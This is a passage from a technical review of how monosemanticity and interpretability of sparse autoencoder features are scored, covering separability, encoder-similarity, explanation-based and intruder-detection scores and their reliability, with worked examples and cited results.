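The SAEs scored higher than the original neurons on every dataset, and did so again on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that SAEs are less polysemantic and that larger ones are better. However, sparsity seems to matter at least as much as size. At each size, the sparser SAE scored higher on all five datasets, and the small SAE with 116 active features scored higher than the large one with 197 on three of the five.

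Part of this pattern may come from a scoring rule. Fereidouni and colleagues set $D$ to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept. This is reasonable for Q, but it also gives a perfect score to a unit that fires on just one koala image. Applying the formula to that unit, with its zeros included, would give about 0.23. Units that fire less often are more likely to get a 1 by chance. With four equally common classes, a unit that fires on two random inputs has a one in four chance of getting a 1. The original neurons can't benefit because they are active on every input. The rule therefore favours SAEs over neurons, and sparse SAEs over less sparse ones, even if their features mean nothing.

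A perfect score of $D=1$ also doesn't show that a unit responds to a single concept. A unit that fired at strength 1 for koalas, 5 for hockey and 10 for tax forms would get that score, because its distributions would be perfectly separate. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, arguing that a unit may still count as monosemantic if the strength of its activation reveals which concept is present. That property is useful for suppressing one concept and leaving the others alone, but a unit can have it while responding to several concepts. They also chose three units that separated the topics in the news data well and tested them on stories that mixed two topics, such as a business story about Microsoft winning an Air Force contract. The activations stayed in the range for the main topic but moved towards the range for the other, which Fereidouni and colleagues describe as polysemantic.

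### Similarity judged by an outside encoder

The scores above all need labels. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) of Pach and colleagues instead measures how similar the images are that activate a unit. It relies on a separate image encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector so that similar images get vectors pointing in similar directions. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$, and let $\tilde a_n$ be the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest activation becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Then

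$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}.$$

This score is the average similarity across all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly.

Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between two images of the same concept and 0.1 between a koala and a hockey game. P's four images form six pairs. Two are within a concept and four are across, so

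$$\mathrm{MS}_P=\frac{2(0.9)+4(0.1)}{6}\approx0.37.$$

All 45 of Q's pairs have similarity 0.9, so its MS is 0.9. The score ranks the two units correctly, and in a user study people agreed with its rankings of real units 82.8% of the time. The 2025 preprint gives a different formula, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. With 1,000 images, that formula would give both P and Q scores below 0.0001, so anyone recomputing the score should use the published formula.

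MS is less sensitive to a rare or weak second concept. A unit that fired equally on nine koalas and one hockey game would score 0.74. If its activation on the hockey game were only 0.2, it would score 0.86, which is hardly different from Q. This is a problem for features like the Golden Gate Bridge one, whose weaker activations are in doubt.

The choice of encoder also strongly affects the MS. In the preprint's appendix, the same neurons in CLIP's last layer have an average MS of 0.01 when the encoder is the image model DINOv2 and 0.48 when it is a smaller version of CLIP. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* attributes such differences to anisotropy, the tendency of an encoder's vectors to cluster around a shared direction. In its tests, the average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2, another vision-language model,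 and 0.07 in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. An MS of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance with CLIP but far above chance with DINOv3.

The neurons' scores are also suspicious because they are nearly identical. With DINOv2, the scores of the best and worst neurons both round to 0.01 in each of the five CLIP layers tested. The likely cause is the rescaling. An original neuron has some activation, positive or negative, on every image, so after rescaling a typical image is in the middle of the range and gets substantial weight. The neuron's MS is then an average over almost all pairs of images, which is about the same for every neuron. Even a neuron with a clear meaning at the top of its range would score only slightly differently. Most SAE features, by contrast, are exactly zero on most images, and those images don't count toward the average. Some of the gap in MS between neurons and SAE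 features therefore reflects how often they are active.

Units that rarely fire cause the opposite problem. A feature that is active on only two images gets its entire score from one pair, and will score close to 1 if those images are near-duplicates. This may explain some of the results for very wide SAEs. Pach and colleagues emphasise that the best feature's MS rises with the size of the SAE, reaching 1.00 in every layer at the largest size. But the worst scores also became more extreme, falling as low as −0.14, and the average in CLIP's last layer rose and then fell. With one type of SAE, it went from 0.12 at the smallest size to 0.19 at four times that size and 0.13 at 64 times. A larger SAE also has more chances of producing a high maximum, so the averages are better evidence than the maximums.

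### Similarity judged by the SAE itself

The Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) from *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* does without an outside encoder. It describes image $n$ by a set $B_n$, which contains every SAE feature whose activation on that image exceeds the feature's own average on the training data. In the version tested, the similarity of two images is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either set:

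$$\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|}.$$

A feature's TMS is the average of this ratio over up to 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of images whose sets both contain the feature. A feature that appears in no image's set gets 0. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose more general formula can give different weights to the features unique to each set. The rationale is that a feature for birds' wings should often appear alongside features for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic feature should appear alongside a more varied mix of features.

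Suppose P and Q are SAE features and each image has 10 features in its set. Suppose also that two images of the same concept share six features, while an image of a koala and an image of a hockey game share only P. The overlap is then $6/14\approx0.43$ within a concept and $1/19\approx0.05$ across concepts. P gets a TMS of 0.18 and Q gets 0.43, so this score also ranks them correctly.

But its values depend on the rest of the SAE. Any two images in the calculation share at least the feature being scored, so their overlap has a minimum. If each image has 10 features in its set, the minimum is 1/19, or 0.05, while with 64 features it is 1/127, or 0.008. Sparser SAEs therefore have an advantage regardless of what their features mean. In the study, SAEs limited to 10 active features per image scored higher than SAEs with 32 or 64 when the limit applied to each image separately. Some of that difference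 could be due to the minimum.

Redundant features also raise TMS. If the SAE contained a second koala feature identical to Q, any two koala images would share seven features instead of six. Q's score would rise from 0.43 to 0.47, even though Q would be unchanged and the dictionary would be slightly worse.

### Sparsity and reconstruction

Sparsity is the easiest property to compute. A unit's firing rate is the fraction of inputs on which it is active. The firing rates of all the features in an SAE sum to L0, the average number of features active on one input. For the sparser Gemma SAE with 65,000 features, L0 is 93, so the average feature fires on about 0.14% of tokens. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* instead uses L0 to mean the fraction of features that are inactive, so a higher number means a sparser SAE.

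Reconstruction has three common measures. Mean squared error is the reconstruction error from the SAE loss, averaged over a dataset. Explained variance, or $R^2$, compares that error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf x}$. Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* gives a formula equivalent to

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\mathbf x-\bar{\mathbf x}\rVert^2},$$

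where $\hat{\mathbf x}$ is again the SAE's reconstruction of $\mathbf x$ and the sums run over the dataset. The third measure, loss recovered, asks how well the model still works when the SAE's output replaces its activations. If $L$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss after the replacement and $L_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activations, then

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_0-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0-L}.$$

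(Here $L_0$ is a loss, not the count of active features.) The percentage can make an SAE look better than it is, because replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much. If the loss were 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the SAE's reconstructions and 11.0 with zeros, the SAE would have recovered 97.5% of the loss, even though an increase from 3.0 to 3.2 could be a serious decline in a language model's performance.

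Researchers understandably adopted sparsity and reconstruction scores as stand-ins for interpretability. These scores need no labels, human raters or language-model judges, and the superposition hypothesis gave some reason to expect meaningful features from a dictionary that does well on both. For a while, researchers had few other ways to score individual units at scale. Pach and colleagues presented MS as a solution to the problem "Sparser = more monosemantic?"

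For P and Q, the answer is no. P fires on 0.4% of the images and Q on 1%, so P is sparser. A unit that fired on one randomly chosen image would be sparser than either. Firing rate measures how selective a unit is regardless of what it selects, and a unit that detects a common concept, such as the colour blue, has to fire often.

Reconstruction error doesn't rank P and Q, because it belongs to the whole dictionary and there is no obvious way to divide it among the features. Deleting a feature and measuring how much the error grows would mostly show how often and how strongly the feature is active, and whether other features can compensate for its loss. Deleting Q would affect 10 images and deleting P only four, but deleting a unit that fired on 500 unrelated images might increase the error more than either. The Kempner Institute's page has a simpler, related measure called "energy", which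 is a feature's average activation over the dataset. Energy is 0.004 for P and 0.01 for Q, and it measures how much the SAE uses each feature, regardless of what the feature means.

Breaking the error down by concept is more informative. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compares the error on each concept's inputs with the variance among those inputs, in an experiment with known concepts. If the two are equal, the SAE is probably producing the same average output for every instance of the concept. If the error is lower, the SAE has captured some of the differences between instances. For example, an SAE that reproduced only an average koala would not represent whether the koala was asleep. This comparison can help find what a dictionary leaves out, but it doesn't score individual features.

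Networks with the same reconstruction error can differ greatly in how many of their neurons are monosemantic. One of the tasks that Jermyn and colleagues gave their toy networks, which aren't SAEs, was to recover the 512 concepts from a compressed version of the input, so the loss was a reconstruction error. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but in one of them 503 of the concepts had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, while others had mostly polysemantic neurons.

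In SAEs, MS and $R^2$ can move in opposite directions. Pach and colleagues varied how many features their SAEs could use for each image. With one feature, the average MS was 0.37 and $R^2$ was 31.3%. With 50 features, the average MS fell to 0.07 and $R^2$ rose to 74.9%. MS is biased towards sparse features, so this doesn't prove that the features became less meaningful. Still, a researcher who chose among these SAEs by $R^2$ would pick the one with the lowest average MS.

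No score in the table below involves changing a unit and observing the effect, so none of them fits the single-role definition.

| Score | What it is computed on | Definition of monosemantic it fits | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio $r$ | Responses to each concept on a list | Single concept, relative to the list | Missing or very broad concepts; poor coverage goes unpunished |
| Correlation with a concept | Activations and labels | Matching | Other properties that go along with the label; searching many units for the best match |
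| Sparse probing | Activations of $k$ units and labels | Matching, if $k=1$ | Help from the other units; easy negative examples |
| Jensen-Shannon separability | Distribution of activations for each label | None exactly; closest to matching | Firing on very few inputs; responding to several concepts at different strengths |
| MS | Activations and an outside encoder's similarities | Similarity | An encoder that rates all images as similar; firing on a few near-duplicates |
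| TMS | Sets of active features in the same SAE | Similarity | Fewer active features per image; redundant features |
| Low firing rate or L0 | Whether each unit is active | None | Anything that makes units fire less |
| Mean squared error (lower is better), $R^2$, loss recovered | Output of the whole SAE | None; describes the dictionary | More features, or more of them active at once |

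## Scores that depend on a written explanation

Most concepts have no labelled examples, and a similarity score doesn't identify what a unit responds to. Many researchers therefore use explanation scores, which measure how well a written description of the unit predicts its activations.

### From activations to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL. As Zhang and Wang summarise it, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron from the five excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation, from 0 to 10, at every token of other excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher.

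Later versions follow the same plan. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE features that works as follows:

1. Run the model on about 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature activates.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed.
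3. Have the explainer write a short explanation.
4. Give the explanation to a second language model, the judge, along with new passages, and have it predict the feature's activity.
5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

One feature activated on phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The explainer described it as activating on words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

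### What the judge has to do

In simulation, the original task, the judge predicts how strongly the unit activates at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features by simulation with Llama 70B would cost about $18,700, compared with less than $700 for either of two simpler tasks, detection and fuzzing.

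In detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the unit. Researchers report either accuracy on a balanced set of passages or the AUC, which is the probability that the judge rates a random activating passage above a random non-activating one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chance is 0.5 for both detection measures and for fuzzing. An explanation that names the right tokens but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

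Purity reverses the direction of prediction. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *FADE*, a set of four scores for how well a description fits a unit. The judge rates whether the described concept is absent from a passage, partly present or clearly present, and the researchers discard the passages in the middle category. They then test whether the unit's activation separates the other two groups. For each activation threshold $j$, let $p_j$ be the share of passages above the threshold that contain the concept, and $r_j$ the share of all the concept's passages that are above it. Purity is the average precision,

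$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j .$$

Purity is 1 if every passage with the concept activates the unit more strongly than every passage without it. If the activations are unrelated to the concept, purity is roughly the share of rated passages that contain the concept, so the chance level differs from unit to unit. In a sample of units from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Puri and colleagues found many with high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% of units with the best simulation scores had slightly lower purity than the sample as a whole.

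*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) gives the same chance levels for simulation and detection, and shows that choices such as which passages to draw can change all four scores considerably. The nominal chance level may also be too low a baseline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations of features. In most of the activating passages, the feature activated most strongly on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the explanation, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language-model judges had 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but a rule that only counted marks did almost as well, at 0.969.

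The judges may not have used these shortcuts. In a separate test on 49 features, Chen compared one judge's simulation scores on the website's passages with its scores on passages cut at random points. The average fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features stayed in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73). When Chen shuffled the explanations for the randomly cut passages, the average dropped to 0.013, so the judge was clearly using the explanations. A fuzzing accuracy of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a rule that ignores the explanation would do on the same passages.

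### The list-of-concepts objection

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025), which proposes a new type of SAE, treats a high explanation score as a sign that a feature represents a single coherent concept. Zhang and Wang argue that this inference fails. Their argument can be put as follows:

1. An explanation gets a high score if it lets the judge predict when the unit activates.
2. If a unit responds to five unrelated concepts, an explanation that lists all five can let the judge do this.
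3. A unit that responds to five unrelated concepts is polysemantic.
4. Therefore, a high explanation score doesn't show that a unit is monosemantic.

The koala example illustrates this if short texts replace the 1,000 images. Unit Q still activates only on the 10 koala texts. A new unit, R, activates equally strongly on all 10 koala texts and all 10 hockey texts, and on nothing else. Suppose the explainer describes Q as "koalas" and R as "koalas or ice hockey". A competent judge could then predict both units' activations perfectly, and both units would get the highest possible score for simulation, detection and purity.

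If the explainer identifies only the koalas, R's simulation score falls to 0.70, its balanced accuracy on detection to 0.75 and its purity to 0.5. R is equally polysemantic in both cases, so these differences come entirely from the explainer. Explanation scores could become worse measures of monosemanticity as explainers improve, because a better explainer is more likely to find every concept on the list.

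Puri and colleagues explicitly allow a feature to encode several unrelated topics as long as its description covers them all. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count "water OR river" as a single concept. Both choices are reasonable for testing whether an explanation is accurate, but the same score can be misleading as a measure of monosemanticity.

In practice, explainers miss some concepts. Puri and colleagues give an example of a feature whose description captured only its main concept, but whose low purity showed that it was polysemantic. Monosemantic units may therefore tend to score higher with current explainers, but you can't tell from the score alone whether a particular unit did well because it has one meaning or because its explanation accurately lists several.

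Low scores are ambiguous too. A low score can mean that the explainer did a poor job, or that the feature is easier to describe by its effect on the output than by its inputs. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words associated with reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. Its detection score was only 0.6.

### Length limits and coherence ratings

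One reply to the objection is to limit the length of explanations. Zhang and Wang instruct their explainer to use at most 15 words. This rules out long lists, but a short explanation can still join unrelated concepts, as in "koalas or ice hockey". A limit also penalises a unit whose single concept takes a long sentence to describe, such as a particular grammatical construction. Explanations can also exceed the limit, and those written under the 15-word instruction averaged 23 words on one set of 28 SAEs.

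On the same SAEs, raising the limit to 60 words increased the average length to 35 words and raised accuracy on Zhang and Wang's own test from 57.3% to 60.2%. This suggests that extra room for lists makes only a small difference. But the explainer was given only the 20 passages that activated each feature most strongly, so a higher limit would not help it list concepts missing from those passages.

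A more direct reply is to rate coherence separately. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, gives a judge a list of concepts with their relevance and asks how strongly they point to one meaning, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (one clear meaning). The judge must also name the theme in a few words or answer "none". The list "koalas, ice hockey" should get a low rating. An explanation of R that mentioned only koalas would get a high coherence rating but fail to predict R's activations on hockey texts.

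Requiring both coherence and accurate prediction seems to be the best answer to the objection. The judge still has to decide how closely related two things must be to count as one concept, and a resourceful judge can find a theme for almost any pair. The requirement also works only if some of the test passages are about hockey.

### Concepts missing from the test

Zhang and Wang describe a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. In a test of 1,000 random tokens, there is a 90% chance that neither comes up. The explanation "Socrates" would then get perfect accuracy, and so would any other explanation that led the judge to answer "not active" every time. For features that are almost always active, a random sample may instead contain no inactive examples.

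Testing on the strongest activations guarantees that the unit is active, but it can't reveal whether the explanation is too broad. If a neuron activates only on dogs, the explanation "animals" looks perfect unless the test also includes cats and horses. Zhang and Wang mention a similar case from OpenAI, in which the explanation "stop" scores well for a feature that really responds to "don't stop" and "can't stop".

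The strongest activations can also mislead the explainer. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on them were concise and good at excluding passages that didn't activate the feature, but missed many of its weaker activations. Explanations based on the whole range of activations covered more of the weaker ones, but were sometimes too broad to be useful. If a researcher both writes and tests explanations with the strongest examples, the score doesn't reflect the weaker activations that the explanations miss.

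As their main compromise, Bills and colleagues tested explanations on five top excerpts and five random ones. This made the scores less noisy, but the sample still contained far more strong activations than ordinary text does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested Bills and colleagues' explanations as claims that a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that mention a concept, and found high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident.

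### Does the score fall when the explanation is wrong?

Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity checks for any formula that compares a unit's activations with a concept. Both start with a unit, its correct concept, and labels marking which inputs contain the concept. The missing labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow ("black cats" for a unit that responds to all cats). The extra labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if the explanation were too broad. The score should fall in both tests.

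They applied the checks to 18 formulas, using real units from vision and language models as well as idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. A formula passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every test. These are some of the results for real units:

| Formula | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
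| Share of active inputs that contain the concept | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fails |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | Fails |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
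| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Passes |

(F1 combines the first two rows of the table into one number. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both activate the unit and contain the concept, divided by the number that do either.)

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Unit Q responds to 10 texts out of 1,000. If an explanation fits those 10 texts and 10 others, it is wrong about only 10 of the 990 texts that don't activate Q, so balanced accuracy drops from 1 to 0.995. If there were 100,000 texts, the drop would be 0.00005. F1 falls to 0.67 in both cases, because half of the texts that fit the explanation don't activate the unit.

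Detection and fuzzing usually report accuracy on a balanced set or AUC, so they can give a nearly perfect score to an explanation that is twice as broad as it should be, unless the non-activating passages include enough near misses. Simulation works with ordinary samples but fails with the top-and-random mixture that Bills and colleagues used. Purity appears to use the same formula as a metric that Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUPRC. They rate that metric as borderline because it passed on real units but failed on some idealised ones.

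Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the formulas on units with known concepts, such as the neurons in the final layer of an image classifier, checking whether each formula scored correct explanations above incorrect ones. Ordinary correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on top-and-random samples got 0.66.

A formula can pass the checks and still be open to the list-of-concepts objection, because the checks test whether it can identify a complete and accurate explanation, however many concepts that explanation contains. If "koalas or ice hockey" is the correct explanation for R, removing the hockey labels should lower the score, and with a good formula it does.

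### DAME and the most dominant features

Zhang and Wang designed their own score, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), to deal with two sampling problems. One is that an ordinary test may contain too few activations, or only strong ones. The other is that an average over randomly chosen features gives a feature that does almost nothing the same weight as one that is involved in nearly every input. They measure a feature's dominance by its average share of the total activation,

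$$\bar\rho_i=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right],$$

and test 20 features from each quarter of the dominance ranking. The ten most frequently active features in an SAE typically account for about 8% of all activation on an input, even though the dictionary has thousands of features.

For each feature, the explainer sees 20 strongly activating passages without the activation values. The judge then answers 20 questions. Each shows one example with high activation, one with medium and one with low, and the judge ranks them by activation using only the explanation. The feature's score is the share of questions with a perfect ranking. There are six possible orders, so random guessing would score about 17% on average.

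Ranking can test whether an explanation distinguishes high activations from medium ones, which a yes-or-no question can't. Zhang and Wang wrote two explanations for each of 80 artificial features, a correct one and one that swapped the high and medium activations. DAME, which uses ranking, gave the correct explanation a higher score for all 80 features, while yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22.

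But predicting a unit's activation strength isn't the same as showing that it has one meaning. Q activates at the same strength on every koala text, so a judge could only guess which of two koala texts was "high" and which was "medium", and Q would get about 50% even with a perfect explanation. A unit that activated strongly on koalas and weakly on hockey could get 100% if its explanation mentioned both in the right order. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that this kind of evidence "does not itself test injectivity", their term for the requirement that each unit has only one concept.

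Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 features. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, and the rest averaged 64.1%. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and 65% of the SAEs showed a gap in this direction. They conclude that the features that contribute most to the model's computation are systematically less monosemantic.

The average gap was small, at 2.3 percentage points, or about one extra mistake in every 43 questions. Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was −0.28, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The gap varied widely between types of SAE. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK SAEs and 5.1 for TopK SAEs, both of which limit the number of active features directly. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang suspect that the settings they used for these two types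 left too many features active at once.

Differences in activation frequency don't explain the gap, which was still 2.1 points when Zhang and Wang compared dominant features with others that were active about equally often. The size of the gap depends on which language models serve as explainer and judge, and it ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points when these were varied on six SAEs. On two SAEs where DAME found gaps of about 10 points, a yes-or-no test of the same features found essentially none, so the gap may have more to do with how strongly features activate than with which inputs activate them.

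Zhang and Wang's experiments on artificial data give better evidence about monosemanticity, because the concepts are known and no judge is needed. They measured how consistently one concept was present whenever a feature was active, on a scale where 1 means always and 0 means no more often than by chance. Dominant features averaged between 0.08 and 0.09, depending on SAE size, and the others between 0.10 and 0.11. This supports the direction of the DAME result, but both groups were so far from 1 that the difference seems minor. In a related analysis, both groups matched "either of these two concepts" better than any one concept, as one would expect from polysemantic features. The DAME result is a good reason to check dominant features separately, but it is weak evidence that they are much more polysemantic than the rest.

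### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, score features without a written explanation. They show a person or a language model five short passages, four that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and ask which is the intruder. The four activating passages all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation strengths, and the score is the average accuracy across all ten. Random guessing would score 20%. People and language models largely agree on which features score well.

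This removes the option of listing concepts, so Q and R get different scores. Suppose the judge looks for a passage unrelated to the others, and guesses if there is more than one. For Q, it always sees four koala texts and an intruder, so it scores 100%. For R, it often sees three koala texts, one hockey text and an intruder, and has to guess between the last two. R's expected score is 75%. A unit that responded equally often to five unrelated concepts would score about 40%, although an explanation listing all five could get a perfect score.

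Intruder detection is worse at finding a rare second concept. If hockey made up only a tenth of R's activations, R would score 85%. The method can also miss a second concept that activates the unit at a different strength from the first. If R activated strongly on koalas and weakly on hockey, the judge would see only koalas at the upper activation levels and only hockey at the lower ones, and R could score 100%.

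Paulo and Belrose tested SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter language model. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest, but it was clearly above chance even for the weakest. For the features with the best overall scores, accuracy stayed above 75% at the lower levels, so their weak activations were also meaningful. Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that needs less compute, which replaces the judge with a small embedding model and measures whether activating passages are more similar to one another than to other passages. It was barely better than chance except for the strongest activations, possibly because it gave too little weight to the tokens on which the features were active.

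A variant of the task can catch a feature that responds to two concepts at different strengths. All five passages activate the feature, but the intruder activates it at a different strength from the other four. If the feature has one meaning and is simply on or off, nothing should distinguish the intruder. When four passages came from the highest activation level and the intruder from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time. When the four came from a low level, it almost never did better than chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. Some may respond weakly to a second concept, but others may respond to a single concept that comes in degrees, and the test can't distinguish these cases.

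## Whether a score stays the same when the procedure is repeated

An explanation score depends partly on choices unrelated to the unit, such as which passages the explainer sees. Van der Ben and colleagues scored one SAE feature five times, with a new random sample of passages each time. The explainer wrote nearly the same description every time, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. A researcher who ran the procedure once could have concluded that the explanation was good or that it was useless. Repeatability doesn't guarantee that a score measures the right thing, but a score can't measure anything well if it varies this much.

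### True scores and errors

Psychologists usually define reliability with the true-score model, which treats an observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

$$X=T+E.$$

The true score is the average that a unit would get over endless repetitions of the procedure. It need not be a correct measure of monosemanticity. If a procedure always gives high scores to explanations that list several concepts, that bias is part of $T$. The error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score, so the two variances add up, and reliability is the share that comes from true differences between units:

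$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

Reliability depends on how much the units' true scores differ as well as on how noisy the procedure is. If both the true scores and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, reliability is 0.5. If the errors stay the same but the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05, reliability falls to 0.2.

The simplest estimate is the test-retest correlation. A researcher scores every unit twice and correlates the two sets of scores. The correlation does not detect a change that affects all units equally, since it would still be 1 if every score rose by 0.2 the second time.

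The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) works with any number of repetitions and can count such shifts as error. In its simplest version, each unit gets $k$ scores. Let $MS_W$ be the average variance of a unit's own scores, and $MS_B$ be $k$ times the variance of the units' averages. Then

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{MS_B-MS_W}{MS_B+(k-1)MS_W}.$$

The ICC is 1 if each unit gets the same score every time and different units get different scores. It is about 0 if the units' average scores differ no more than they would from random error alone, and it can be slightly negative.

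Cronbach's alpha estimates the reliability of a total made up of $k$ parts, such as the questions in a questionnaire or repeated scorings of a unit. With $\sigma_i^2$ as the variance of part $i$ across units and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ as the variance of the total,

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right).$$

Alpha grows with the number of parts because their errors partly cancel. If every part has the same reliability $\rho$, alpha equals $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $k$ is the number of parts. Five scorings with a reliability of 0.35 each would have an alpha of 0.73, even though any one of them alone would be unreliable.

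Van der Ben and colleagues follow a common guideline under which an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and anything higher is excellent. Researchers often ask for an alpha of at least 0.7. These thresholds are conventions. Even at 0.9, the typical error is about a third of the standard deviation of the scores ($\sqrt{1-0.9}\approx0.32$). An error of that size would be fine for comparing large groups of features but might be too large for picking the one feature that triggers an alarm.

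### Repeating an explanation score

Van der Ben and colleagues tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity on SAE features from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- **Draw.** They took five random draws of 10 passages from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly.
- **Corpus.** They took passages from the Pile (the mixed collection of text used to train the SAEs), from C4 (cleaned web text), from Wikipedia and from computer code on GitHub.
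- **Explainer.** Google's Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations.
- **Wording.** They scored each explanation and three paraphrases of it.

Gemini Flash was always the judge. These are the ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
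| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing made little difference to simulation and detection scores. Changing the explainer mattered more, although detection scores stayed fairly stable. Drawing new passages reduced reliability the most, leaving all eight ICCs poor and those for simulation and purity no better than zero.

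The rankings changed too. On Pythia, the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw of passages overlapped with the top ten in another draw no more than two random sets of ten would. Fuzzing did best, with about six times the overlap expected by chance, but still only two or three of the ten features were the same. When only the wording of the explanation changed, about nine of the top ten by detection stayed the same. A researcher who inspects only the top-scoring features could therefore get an almost entirely different list after resampling the passages.

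Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three types of SAE and estimated how much the draw, the corpus and the type of SAE each contributed to the variation in scores. On Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variation in simulation scores, the corpus for 38% and the type of SAE for 2%. For purity, the draw accounted for 63% and the type of SAE for almost nothing. The type of SAE accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores on Apertus, and for 3% or less in the other seven combinations of model and score.

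The comparison is a little uneven because it sets four parts of the procedure against one property of the SAE. The percentages also add up to about 100 while leaving out stable differences between features, so they are not shares of all the variation. But the practical conclusion seems right. If two papers use different passages and report different average scores for their SAEs, the passages could easily explain the difference.

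### What else can lower an ICC

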